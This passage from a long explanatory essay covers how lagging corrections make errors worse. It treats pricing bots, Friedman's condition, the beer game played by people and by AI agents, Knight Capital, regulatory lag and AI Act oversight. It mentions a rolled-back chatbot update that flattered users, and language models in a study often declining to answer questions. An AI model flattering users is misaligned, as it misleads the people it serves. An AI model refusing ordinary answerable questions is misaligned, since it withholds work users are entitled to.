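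Undercutting a rival slightly makes obvious sense. Charging 27% more can make sense too. AskWoody, a computing website, relays Eisen's guess that the dearer seller did not own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in. The trouble came from combining the two rules. Each time both programs had updated, the price had changed by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.27059 = 1.268

so it rose by nearly 27% per round. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln 1.268, or about 2.9 rounds.

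The length of a round can be worked out from the prices. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Heer, 2011) quotes the opening of Eisen's post, which gives the cheaper new copy's price as $1,730,045.91. The more expensive copy would have cost about $2.2 million at that point, and ten rounds would have raised its price to $23.7 million. January Magazine reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 April until they peaked on 18 April. If the first figure dates from 8 April, the programs completed one round a day and the price doubled every 2.9 days. A seller who relied on repeated small corrections would have needed a lag of less than 4.2 days.

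The sellers' actual lag seems to have been much longer. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, reports that the cheaper seller noticed on 18 April and cut the price to $106.23, and the other program then changed its price to $134.97. If the climb had begun from similar prices, it would have taken about 51 rounds to reach the peak, or just over seven weeks at one round a day. Meanwhile, according to the post that Heer quotes, 15 used copies were on sale from $35.54. A program that compared its price with those could have stopped raising it long before it reached a million dollars.

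Despite the delay, the correction removed the whole error at once, because a seller can change a price by any amount in one step. But it did not change the multipliers. Anderson found the price back at $237.19 on 23 April, and AskWoody saw a new copy at $976.98 three days later. To end the growth, somebody had to reduce the product of the multipliers to 1 or less. If the more expensive seller had added 0.1% to the other's price instead of 27%, the product would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have fallen slowly.

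A manager can estimate the doubling time of any growing error from two counts, without knowing the rules behind it:

doubling time = days between counts × ln 2 ÷ ln(later count ÷ earlier count)

If clerks find 40 accounts using the refund trick on Monday and 70 on Thursday, the doubling time is about 3.7 days. The clerks must have searched equally hard both times, or the figure will partly reflect the change in their effort.

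### When the limit is too strict or too generous

The model assumes unlimited growth, but the number of people willing to use a trick may be limited. Suppose only 500 of the shop's customers would ever use it. Growth would slow as the number of accounts approached 500, and on day 21 there would be about 360 instead of 1,280. After that, the total loss would rise at a roughly steady rate. The limit helps only if it is low enough for the shop to afford the loss. A manager who relies on such a limit should be able to state it and justify it.

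An early halt can also contain the error if it comes within the limit, even when the new rule comes later. If the shop stopped paying claims with the suspicious wording on day 4, it could hold the trick to about 25 accounts while the policy-setters took the other 17 days to write a better rule.

A new rule can also do more than the equation describes. In the equation, people keep removing part of the error while its cause remains, but a good rule might make the trick useless to everyone at once. The growth would then end on day 21, and the lag would determine only how much damage had built up. The limit matters again if the rule works only partly, or if customers find another wording. Each new wording could then spread for 21 days before the desk responded.

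In one respect the model is too generous, because it allows a correction of any size. Stein points out that a correction with a maximum strength can hold a growing error only while the error is small. He cites media reports that this was behind the crash of a prototype Saab Gripen fighter in 1989, whose control surfaces could move only so fast. (The official investigation had not yet finished.)

Suppose the refund desk's clerks also have a maximum, 200 accounts closed a day. At a growth rate of 0.231 per day, they can keep up with at most 866 accounts, even with perfect information. On day 15 there are 320 accounts, which add about 74 a day, so the clerks would soon clear them. By day 21 there are 1,280, which add about 296 a day, so the number would keep rising despite the clerks' work, by about 96 a day at first and then faster.

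## Checking whether late corrections make matters worse

The refund trick kept growing, so even a late correction moved the rule in the right direction. When conditions swing back and forth, a late correction can move it in the wrong one. Suppose false claims at the invented refund desk rise and fall over a 30-day cycle, peaking just before payday, and the rule sets how much proof a customer must supply. If nobody changes the rule, the agents wrongly pay up to 100 claims a day at the peak and wrongly refuse up to 100 a day fifteen days later.

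When false claims peak, the managers see them and demand more proof. If the stricter rule takes effect 15 days later, the agents are already too strict by then, and wrong refusals rise from 100 a day to 200. The managers see those refusals and relax the rule just before false claims peak again. They read the reports and revise the policy twice a month, but the desk would do better if they stopped revising it.

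### Friedman's condition

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman worked out when this happens. He wanted to know whether a government that tried to maintain full employment would steady the economy or unsettle it. Let x be the fluctuation that would occur without any policy, and y the effect of the policy. People experience x + y, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

variance = σx² + σy² + 2rσxσy

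Here σx and σy are the standard deviations of x and y, which measure their typical size. The correlation r runs from −1, when the policy always pushes against the fluctuation, to +1, when it always pushes the same way. The policy reduces the variance only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

r < −σy ÷ (2σx)

A policy whose effects are uncorrelated with the fluctuation makes matters worse, because it adds its own variance, σy². If the policy's effects are as large as the fluctuation, their correlation with it, r, must be below −0.5 for the policy to reduce the total variance.

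That standard is hard to meet. Suppose the desk is always either 100 claims too lenient or 100 too strict, and each correction shifts it by 100 claims. A correction in the right direction removes the error, while one in the wrong direction doubles it and quadruples its square. The managers therefore have to be right more than 75% of the time to do better than making no corrections, and managers who are right 60% of the time make the desk less steady. If each correction were 50 claims, they would only need to be right more than 62.5% of the time.

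According to *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?*, this "formal analysis" was his most important contribution to the study of stabilisation policy, though economists have paid it little attention since he won the prize in 1976. Friedman was partly responsible, because when he argued for fixed rules he played down the algebra in favour of looser empirical arguments. The algebra counts against corrections that are badly timed or too strong for their timing, but it doesn't favour fixed rules in general.

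### How late is too late

For a regular cycle, the correlation depends only on how large a part of the cycle the lag takes up:

r = −cos(360° × lag ÷ length of cycle)

A correction as strong as the swing makes matters worse if it arrives more than a sixth of a cycle late. A correction of any strength makes matters worse if it arrives between a quarter and three-quarters of a cycle late. In a 30-day cycle, a sixth is 5 days and a quarter is 7.5 days. The table shows the largest daily error that remains at the refund desk after correction. Without correction, it would be 100 claims.

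| Lag | Correction as strong as the swing | Correction half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| 3 days | 62 | 66 |
| 5 days | 100 | 87 |
| 7.5 days | 141 | 112 |
| 15 days | 200 | 150 |
| 21 days | 162 | 125 |

At a lag of 5 days, correcting at half strength works best, but it removes only 13% of the swing. At the desk's actual lag of 21 days, every correction does harm. With that lag, the managers could usefully correct only swings that take more than 84 days, or more than 126 days if they correct at full strength.

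A correction starts to help again once it is more than three-quarters of a cycle late, because it arrives in time for the next swing. A correction exactly 30 days late would be perfect. Managers shouldn't rely on the delay happening to be the right length, but if they know the cycle is regular, they can write the calendar into the rule, so that the agents ask for more proof in the days before payday. The lag then doesn't matter until the cycle changes.

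### Correcting the same error twice

So far the managers have responded to the underlying swing. In practice they see that swing mixed with the results of their earlier corrections, and some of those corrections haven't taken effect yet. Responding to this mixture can create a swing where there was none.

Suppose the desk refuses 100 too many claims a day for some steady reason. This error doesn't grow by itself, so the earlier equation for a delayed correction loses its growth term and becomes

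x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

As before, k is the fraction of the visible error that the managers remove each day, and τ is the lag in days. The error dies away only if k × τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At that limit, the error keeps swinging by the same amount, and each full cycle lasts four times the lag because each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Above the limit, the swings grow larger.

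With a 5-day lag, k = 0.2 gives 1 and the error settles, while k = 0.4 gives 2 and it doesn't. If the managers adjust the rule once a day, the error develops like this (a minus sign means that the agents now refuse too few claims):

| Share of the visible error removed each day | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 70 | 44 | 15 |
| 20% | 0 | −60 | 25 |
| 40% | −100 | −140 | 225 |

In the middle row, the managers have solved the problem by day 5, but their reports still show 100 excess refusals, so they keep loosening the rule. In the bottom row, they turn a steady error of 100 into swings of more than 200.

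The limit is slightly stricter for daily steps than in the continuous equation. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studies groups of AI agents whose false claims spread while a checking agent looks for evidence. For errors that barely fade on their own, the largest safe correction per step is 2 sin(π ÷ (4δ + 2)), where δ is the age of the information in steps. This is 28% a day for information 5 days old and about 7% for information 21 days old. With a 21-day lag, the managers would have to stay below 2% a day to avoid any overshoot.

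Committees that revise policies slowly should therefore correct only part of an error at a time. If that would take too long, they can list the changes already under way and subtract the expected effect of each from the error they see. They could then correct all of the remaining error at once, if they know roughly how much each change will do. A committee that can't predict this can make one change and wait for the results before making another.

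### The beer distribution game

People tend to do none of these things. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published in a journal in 1989), Sterman tested how people manage a stock of goods under delay. He used the beer distribution game, in which players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how much beer to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

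Customers bought four cases a week until week 5, then eight for the rest of the game. Nothing else disturbed demand, yet the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, around week 20. Players ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much when the orders arrived, in a cycle that lasted 21 weeks on average. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, which used no more information than the players had. These results come from 11 games with 44 players, including students and executives. Sterman had records of 48 games but discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors, and discarding them slightly favoured the better players.

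The main cause was that players forgot what they had already ordered. Sterman compares them to a diner who is still hungry and orders another meal each time the waiter passes. On average, players took only 34% of their outstanding orders into account. One factory manager ignored outstanding orders entirely and ordered about 65% of the shortfall each week. Beer took three weeks to arrive, so k × τ was about 1.95, well over the limit, and the factory's stock later rose to 69 cases. Another manager received even more erratic orders but counted all outstanding orders and corrected 35% of the gap each week. The orders this manager placed varied less than the orders the factory received.

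The players had full authority over their orders and used it every week, but many said afterwards that they had felt helpless. When Sterman asked them to draw what customers had bought, most drew a rise to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases a week and then a collapse. Demand had in fact risen and stayed up, but the players thought it had swung because their own orders had made their stock swing. Many thought that better forecasts of demand would have helped, although even a perfect forecast doesn't stop someone from repeatedly reordering beer that is already on order. A full log of revisions is therefore poor evidence that people direct an operation, unless somebody has checked whether the revisions helped or made matters worse.

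Practice may help. Fu and Gonzalez's *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* reports that players improved significantly when they repeated the game. However, policy-setters seldom get to repeat the same shift.

### Fires and other simulations

The kind of delay matters as well as its length. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder used a simulated forest fire in which the player sends out fire-fighting units from a base while the fire spreads. Earlier experiments by Brehmer had found that people cope with the time it takes units to travel and put out a fire by quickly learning to send many units at once. They have much more trouble when orders take time to have any effect or when reports from the units arrive late. This may be because players can watch a unit travel across the map but have to infer the other delays.

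Even when people allowed for travel time, they did so crudely. Ten students fought 28 fires each on a map of 324 squares. Fires near the base needed one unit, while distant fires needed four because they would have spread by the time help arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They still lost 5.7 squares to each distant fire, when correct orders from the starting positions would have limited the loss to four. In a second experiment with 40 students, some could not move units before a fire began, and those students did not distinguish at all between fires that needed few units and fires that needed many.

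A fire is a growing error, so sending every resource at once is wasteful but usually works. A manager who learned that habit from emergencies will do badly with an error that swings back and forth, because a massive response to old information is then the worst choice.

The experimental evidence on the length of the delay is less consistent than the mathematics. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), people adjusted a stock when their own actions also altered the disturbance affecting it. Strengthening that side effect worsened their performance, but slowing it had no detectable effect. Later work, including *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), reported that delay does worsen performance.

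### AI systems as the players

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had AI agents play all four roles in the beer game and compared them with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. The best arrangement used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, with carefully written instructions, shared data and limits on orders. Its average costs over 30 games were up to 80% lower than the students'. Many older models, playing without shared information, had costs about ten times the students'.

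Some games could be very expensive even when the average cost was low. The same agents facing the same customer demand placed different orders from one run to the next, and the differences grew over the weeks and along the chain towards the factory. Asking a model several times and combining its answers did not remove the problem, so the cause was more than random variation in single answers. Further training on the results of the whole chain helped most. A fixed budget for each agent also helped, because it prevented an agent that had run out of beer from responding with an enormous order.

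Itkin tested the effect of delay more directly by having language models estimate numbers together while an outside program sent them corrections. With a longer lag, the errors varied more in five of the six models. That analysis was exploratory, and a larger study with 400 factual questions could not establish whether the longer lag made the answers more or less stable, largely because the models often declined to answer. Replacing the policy-setters with an AI system does not by itself remove the risk of overshooting, even though better players now exist.

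### Knight Capital

A correction can also make a problem worse because people have misunderstood its cause. This happened at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order penalising the firm, describes the events.

On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere and never retested the old code. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

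On 1 August the day went as follows:

- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- At 9:30 the market opened. Seven servers worked correctly, while the eighth sent orders without stopping. Senior staff saw large holdings build up in one account, but the monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind under the volume.
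- While the orders continued, the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.
- After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders.

By then 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) adds that the loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

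In Friedman's terms, the attempted fix had a positive correlation with the error. Removing the newest change is usually a sensible first guess, and it worked for OpenAI's flattering chatbot update, but at Knight the old version was the faulty one. The staff acted quickly enough, but they changed a live system without knowing what was wrong with it. Disconnecting the servers would have required no diagnosis, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do that. The SEC's order gives no separate figure for the losses after the attempted fix, so it is unclear how much the mistake added to them.

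### Telling a swing from a lasting change

Friedman and others concluded that governments should follow a fixed rule, such as letting the money supply grow at a constant rate, instead of trying to respond to events. For AI operations, that would mean writing a policy and not revising it.

Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, tested this advice on a simple mathematical model of an economy. They found that a weak correction always beat the fixed rule if disturbances tended to persist from one period to the next, however long or variable the lags. Variable lags called for gentler policy, but long lags called for stronger policy, which seems to contradict the overshoot rule. In the model, though, policy-makers saw the previous period's result immediately. Their actions began to work soon afterwards and built up gradually in a pattern they knew, whereas at the refund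 desk nothing happens for 21 days.

What the two analyses share is more useful. A correction helps if the old information still points the right way. Managers can test that with their own records, by calculating the correlation between the error on each day and the error one revision lag earlier. Call this the persistence. By Friedman's condition, correcting a given fraction of the old error helps only if the fraction is less than twice the persistence, and the best fraction equals the persistence. For the payday cycle, the persistence is 0.81 after 3 days and −0.31 after 21 days, so managers with a 21-day lag should leave the rule alone. (The records have to come from a period when nobody changed the policy, or the managers have to add back the effect of their changes.)

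When a shift lasts, the persistence is close to 1 and a fixed rule fails badly. Without the late revision, the carrier's change would have caused 54,000 extra wrong refusals in 90 days instead of 12,600. If every player in the beer game had kept ordering four cases a week, the retailer would have fallen four cases further behind every week. Bratman's presumption in favour of a standing policy is reasonable for the payday cycle but indefensible for the carrier's change.

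A temporary rise in errors and a lasting one look the same at first. After ten days of rising errors, the judge can't tell from the figures alone whether the rise will reverse, and so needs other evidence.

The best evidence of whether a change will last is its cause. A carrier that has rewritten its procedures won't go back in a fortnight, and one telephone call can establish whether it has rewritten them. If nobody knows the cause, older records may show whether the same figure has risen and fallen before, preferably over several cycles. The judge should also compare the turning points with the dates of past revisions. Overshooting produces swings about four or five times as long as the lag, so a desk with a 21-day lag and errors that rise and fall every three months may be causing the swings itself. Its managers can find out by leaving the policy unchanged for a while and watching whether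 the swings shrink.

Managers sometimes have to act before they know whether an error will last. Suppose the desk is 100 claims too lenient. The managers think there is a three-in-four chance that it will still be that lenient when a new rule takes effect, and a one-in-four chance that it will have swung to 100 claims too strict. The expected error is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 claims too lenient, so half the full correction gives the smallest expected squared error. At even odds the expected error is zero, so the managers should make no correction and spend their time finding the cause.

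## Judging how much direction slow-moving law provides

The refund desk's managers must write rules that fit what legislators, regulators and courts have decided a shop owes its customers. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of reasons, law is among the influences furthest from any single refusal. It is also the slowest to change. If the shop needs three weeks to revise a rule and a legislature needs years, new law will not correct the desk during a shift. Existing law can still direct the desk if it gives the right answer for the new situation, or if it assigns responsibility for responding to somebody closer to the agents.

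### Lag as a reward for efficiency

*Regulatory lag* now usually means the delay between a change in a regulated activity and the matching change in law or regulation. Economists first used the term more narrowly, for the delay between a change in a water or electricity company's costs and the next change in its prices. Where a single company supplies an area, a regulator often sets prices that cover the company's costs and a fair profit, but reviews them only every few years.

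The economist Alfred Kahn, in *The Economics of Regulation* (1970), saw this lag as an advantage. If prices followed costs immediately, a company's profit would be the same whether it saved money or wasted it. Suppose new pumps cost a water company $12 million and save it $5 million a year. With four years until the next review, the company keeps $20 million of savings, so it buys the pumps. With annual reviews it keeps only $5 million, so it doesn't buy them, and customers never get the lower prices the pumps would later have allowed.

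Under this arrangement, a company can also save money by neglecting its pipes, and a frozen price can leave it short of money when costs rise quickly, as they did in the 1970s. But the arrangement works fairly well in steady times because the regulator freezes only the price. The company sees its costs every day, is free to respond to them, and profits if it responds well. At the refund desk, by contrast, the frozen rule dictated the response.

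### The pacing problem and rules that are still right

Gary Marchant, a law professor, wrote about the broader lag in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He calls it the *pacing problem* and says it arises because many laws assume that technology will stay as it was when legislators wrote them, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

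Acting earlier has its own problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. An AI agent's instructions stay easy to change, but the organisation around it becomes harder to change. A shop that had dismissed its clerks would need to hire 208 people before it could go back to checking every claim.

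Lyria Bennett Moses, another legal scholar, objects that the picture of law racing after technology hides which rules are actually out of date, and why. Most rules still work after a technical change. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) sorts the problems into four kinds, which an AI operation might raise like this:

- People do something new that needs a rule of its own, such as running agents that no named person answers for.
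- Nobody is sure how an old rule applies, for instance whether a company must honour what its agent promised.
- A rule covers too much or too little, because its authors listed the uses they knew about.
- A rule has lost its point, for example because it assumes that an official reads every file before signing it.

A court or tribunal can often settle how an old rule applies without new legislation. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a reduced fare for bereaved travellers. Fifteen months later, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate the passenger under the ordinary law on careless misstatements.

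Some old rules need no remedy. If the refund desk serves customers in the EU, the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive leaves a parcel at the seller's risk until the customer, or someone the customer chose, physically has it. That rule gave the right answer about parcels stuck at the pick-up point from the first day of the shift, while the shop's much newer rule gave the wrong one. But the directive did not guide the agents because the shop had not put that test into their instructions, so a customer who was refused a refund would have had to complain or sue.

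Bennett Moses's sorting helps a judge find the rule that has failed, but it doesn't make that rule any quicker to change.

### How long a safety standard takes

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took to develop 58 significant standards issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, from announcing work on a standard to publishing the final version. The quickest standard took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years. If the refund desk faced a shift every 90 days, it would face about 31 in 93 months.

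Even these figures leave out part of the lag. GAO measured from when OSHA announced the work, perhaps long after somebody first noticed the hazard, to when it published the standard, when employers may not yet have complied. GAO also counted only finished standards, so it left out the silica standard that OSHA began in 1997 and was still working on in 2012.

However, OSHA is unusually slow. The Washington Times (2012) reports that OSHA's process for setting standards takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. Officials and experts told GAO that the main causes were procedures added since 1980, changing priorities and strict review by the courts. OSHA must show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each industry it affects. Its staff visit workplaces to gather evidence, usually only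 with the employer's consent. Developing an industry survey and getting it approved adds at least a year.

Deadlines seem to help. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the standards, and those took an average of 55 months. Congress also excused at least three of them from some procedures, so the timetable may not explain the whole difference. Not every fast standard survived, however. The 15-month standard updated the exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once. A court later struck it down because OSHA had not justified each limit separately, and the old limits came back.

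### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act, a broad law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, is taking about as long as an average OSHA standard. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Most of the Act was due to apply two years after that. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, during the negotiations.

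The rules for high-risk systems then fell behind schedule. High-risk systems are those that affect product safety or serve certain sensitive purposes, such as judging whether somebody can repay a loan. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write technical standards to help companies comply. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the proposal would have started the rules after a transition period that began once the standards were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. Companies would not have known the exact start date in advance. The legislators instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August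 2028 for those built into products. The European Union's amending regulation cites late standards, the slow creation of national authorities and the risk of much higher costs as reasons for the postponement.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the site of the EU's diplomatic service, confirms that legislators gave this part of the omnibus priority because the August date was close. The EU can therefore change a law in eight months under pressure, although here it mainly postponed the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Raposo considers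 the Act too demanding, and a postponement addresses neither that complaint nor the concerns of people who want stricter rules.

In early December 2026, the Act applies only in part. Its bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models are in force, and a new ban on AI-generated sexual images of real people who haven't consented took effect on 2 December. The high-risk rules won't apply to stand-alone systems for another year. In October, the European Parliament counted one finished standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

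The table shows how many extra wrong refusals the carrier's change would cause if the refund desk had to wait for each of these processes.

| Process | Time | Extra wrong refusals at 600 a day |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own revision | 21 days | 12,600 |
| AI Act amendment, from proposal to entry into force | 250 days | 150,000 |
| OSHA standard with a timetable from Congress or a court | 55 months | 1,000,000 |
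| AI Act, from proposal to the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems | 79 months | 1,450,000 |
| Average OSHA standard | 93 months | 1,700,000 |

A shop can change its refund rule without waiting for a legislature. But when a benefits office's agents apply conditions set by statute, the legislature is the policy-setter, and regulatory lag is part of the office's revision lag. Under the doubling-time rule, if each correction took 93 months, repeated corrections could contain only errors that take more than five years to double.

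### What Article 14 requires

The Act's rule on human oversight, Article 14, is among the postponed parts. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected performance, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system with a button or something similar.

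The article sets no time limit for any of this. The word "effectively" might imply one, since an override achieves little once the damage is permanent, but a court or a technical standard would have to set the limit.

One paragraph, on systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, makes a time limit unnecessary. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, however long they take. (The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is considered disproportionate.) With a similar rule at the refund desk, clerks would again have to confirm decisions before they took effect.

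Article 14 mostly covers halting a system and correcting individual outcomes. It doesn't require anyone to ask whether the policy is still right. The duty to let people detect unexpected performance comes closer to requiring this, as does a separate duty on providers to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for that monitoring.

*Regulating AI Agents* finds a gap between the duties of the company that supplies a system and those of the organisation that uses it. The supplier must build in oversight measures or specify them for the user. The user must assign competent people with authority, monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and suspend it when certain risks arise. But the Act doesn't clearly oblige the user to implement the oversight measures the supplier specifies, even though the user is most likely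 to encounter a change first. The paper traces such gaps to the Act's assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. It also points out that an automatic kill switch works only if somebody has specified the triggering event in advance, which is difficult when agents face unfamiliar situations.

Many operations would fall outside Article 14 even if it applied today, because most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The article would cover a bank's desk for assessing borrowers, but probably not a shop's refund desk.

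The amended Act may also discourage companies from updating their policies. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether new standing instructions would count as such a change, but if they did, a company could keep its exemption by leaving an outdated policy in place.

### When keeping an old rule is a decision

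Changing conditions can alter a rule's effect even when its text stays the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this *policy drift* in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). The US federal minimum wage, for example, reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009, and Congress left it unchanged over the next 16 years while prices rose by about half. By 2025, the wage bought only what $4.83 had bought in 2009.

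Sometimes nobody chooses drift, because nobody has noticed it or has anything better to propose. In *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), Hacker and Paul Pierson describe another kind, in which leaders have workable alternatives but don't adopt them because organised groups profit from the old rule. Leaving a policy alone was therefore a choice only if the people in charge had a workable alternative, as well as knowing about the change and being able to act. It also helps to ask who gained from the delay.

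Suppose the refund desk's managers learn about the pick-up points on day 12 and never revise the rule. Each wrong refusal costs the shop $20 in lost business but saves it a refund of, say, $50, so the shop gains $30 each time, or $18,000 a day. If the managers have seen these figures and could suspend the refusals, but keep postponing the subject to the next meeting, they have decided to keep the money. They cannot blame the agents or an old policy, because they choose every day to let the refusals continue.

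Delay is harder to judge when an agency has a crowded agenda. GAO heard that OSHA's work on one standard had taken attention away from several others. An agency that compares two hazards and deals with the worse one first has decided to let the other wait, but it has made no such decision about a hazard it never considered when setting its priorities.

When a body can't agree on a change, whoever blocks it makes the decision. If six of the seven people on the refund committee want to suspend the rule and the head of fraud vetoes the suspension, the head of fraud is directing the missing-parcel refusals. The judge should look for the rejected proposal as well as the policy in force, because the proposal shows there was an alternative and the minutes may show who opposed it.

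### What slowness is worth

Some slowness is deliberate. GAO reports the view that OSHA's process takes time so that it can balance protection for workers against the burden on employers. A factory that spends millions on new equipment needs some assurance that the rules will last. Public hearings, where opponents can question each other's evidence, may expose mistakes before they become law. Consultation can even shorten the recognition lag. If the shop had asked a carrier to comment on its refund rule, the carrier might have mentioned its plans for pick-up points.

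People also defend slow procedures as a protection against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, because it is harder to slip a favour to one company into a rule that spends months in public view. But openness offers more protection than delay does, since a long process also favours participants who can afford to stay to the end. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the European committee writing the AI standards draws its members largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but they often lack the money or don't know that they can.

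Slow-moving law isn't necessarily predictable either. For eight months, companies in the EU had to prepare for rules on high-risk AI systems without knowing whether the rules would apply that August.

Workers can die while a safety rule is delayed. According to testimony to the US Senate HELP Committee, which deals with labour, the federal Chemical Safety Board recommended a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. Two years later, an explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers, and three years after that, a series of iron dust explosions killed five more. Nearly six years after the recommendation, there was still no rule. Even if OSHA had started work on the day of the recommendation, at its average pace it would have issued the rule too late for all 19. OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983 because it found the required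 evidence too difficult to assemble.

The case for slowness is strongest when a rule settles something lasting. It makes sense to consult for years about what a shop owes a customer whose parcel never came, because the answer may stand for decades. What one carrier means by "delivered" this month is a different matter, and law should leave it to people who can find out and respond quickly. (A regulator can also approve certain changes in advance.)

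### Outcomes, methods and expiry dates

Legislators can make a rule last longer by stating the outcome they want instead of the method. US employers, for example, must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. In 2009, after holiday crowds crushed a worker to death at a large retailer, OSHA used that general duty to penalise the employer without needing a standard on crowds. Rules about methods become outdated sooner. OSHA adopted many industry standards in its early years, and GAO found that the vast majority had never changed, despite decades of new machinery.

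Outcome rules have their own delay, because inspectors may be able to prove a breach only after the harm has occurred. New Zealand's Building Act 1991 moved builders from detailed prescriptions towards performance requirements, such as keeping water out. Inspectors can check a prescribed method during construction, but a wall has to stand through several winters before they can tell whether it keeps water out. Thousands of houses later leaked, and many owners discovered the rot years after the builders had left.

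People who must obey an outcome rule also want to know what will satisfy it. Article 14 mostly states what people must be able to do and leaves open how they should do it. Companies looked to the technical standards for the methods, and the lack of those standards became a reason to postpone the law. By stating an outcome, the law moved part of the lag from the legislature to the standards bodies.

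Rules that set outcomes and rules that specify methods can work together. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company following the official standards complies with the matching requirements, but the company may choose another method. The outcome can then stay binding while the recommended methods change, provided somebody keeps them up to date.

Another remedy for drift is a *sunset clause*, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. An ordinary law stays in force if legislators do nothing, but supporters of a law with a sunset clause have to win a vote to keep it. The US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. Its opponents only had to prevent a renewal. Renewal can also become routine, with no real review.

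A milder version requires a review but leaves the rule in force meanwhile. The Clean Air Act requires regular reviews of the limits on certain air pollutants, and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that this requirement had helped their work. OSHA is not required to review its standards regularly.

The choice between expiry and review should depend on who would suffer if nobody acted. A rule that lets agents refuse missing-parcel claims could expire every few months, because the shop would then have to justify it again and has a strong reason to remember to do so. A customer's right to a refund should stay in force during its review, since otherwise a shop could end the right by letting it expire.

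## Setting halts, limits and slower speeds in advance

Managers who need 21 days to change a rule can make some of their decisions before a shift happens. They can specify when the agents must stop, approve a replacement rule that nobody needs yet, or give each instruction an end date. They can also run the agents more slowly, so that less goes wrong before people respond. Stock exchanges have long used automatic halts because prices can collapse faster than people can decide what to do.

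### The Flash Crash

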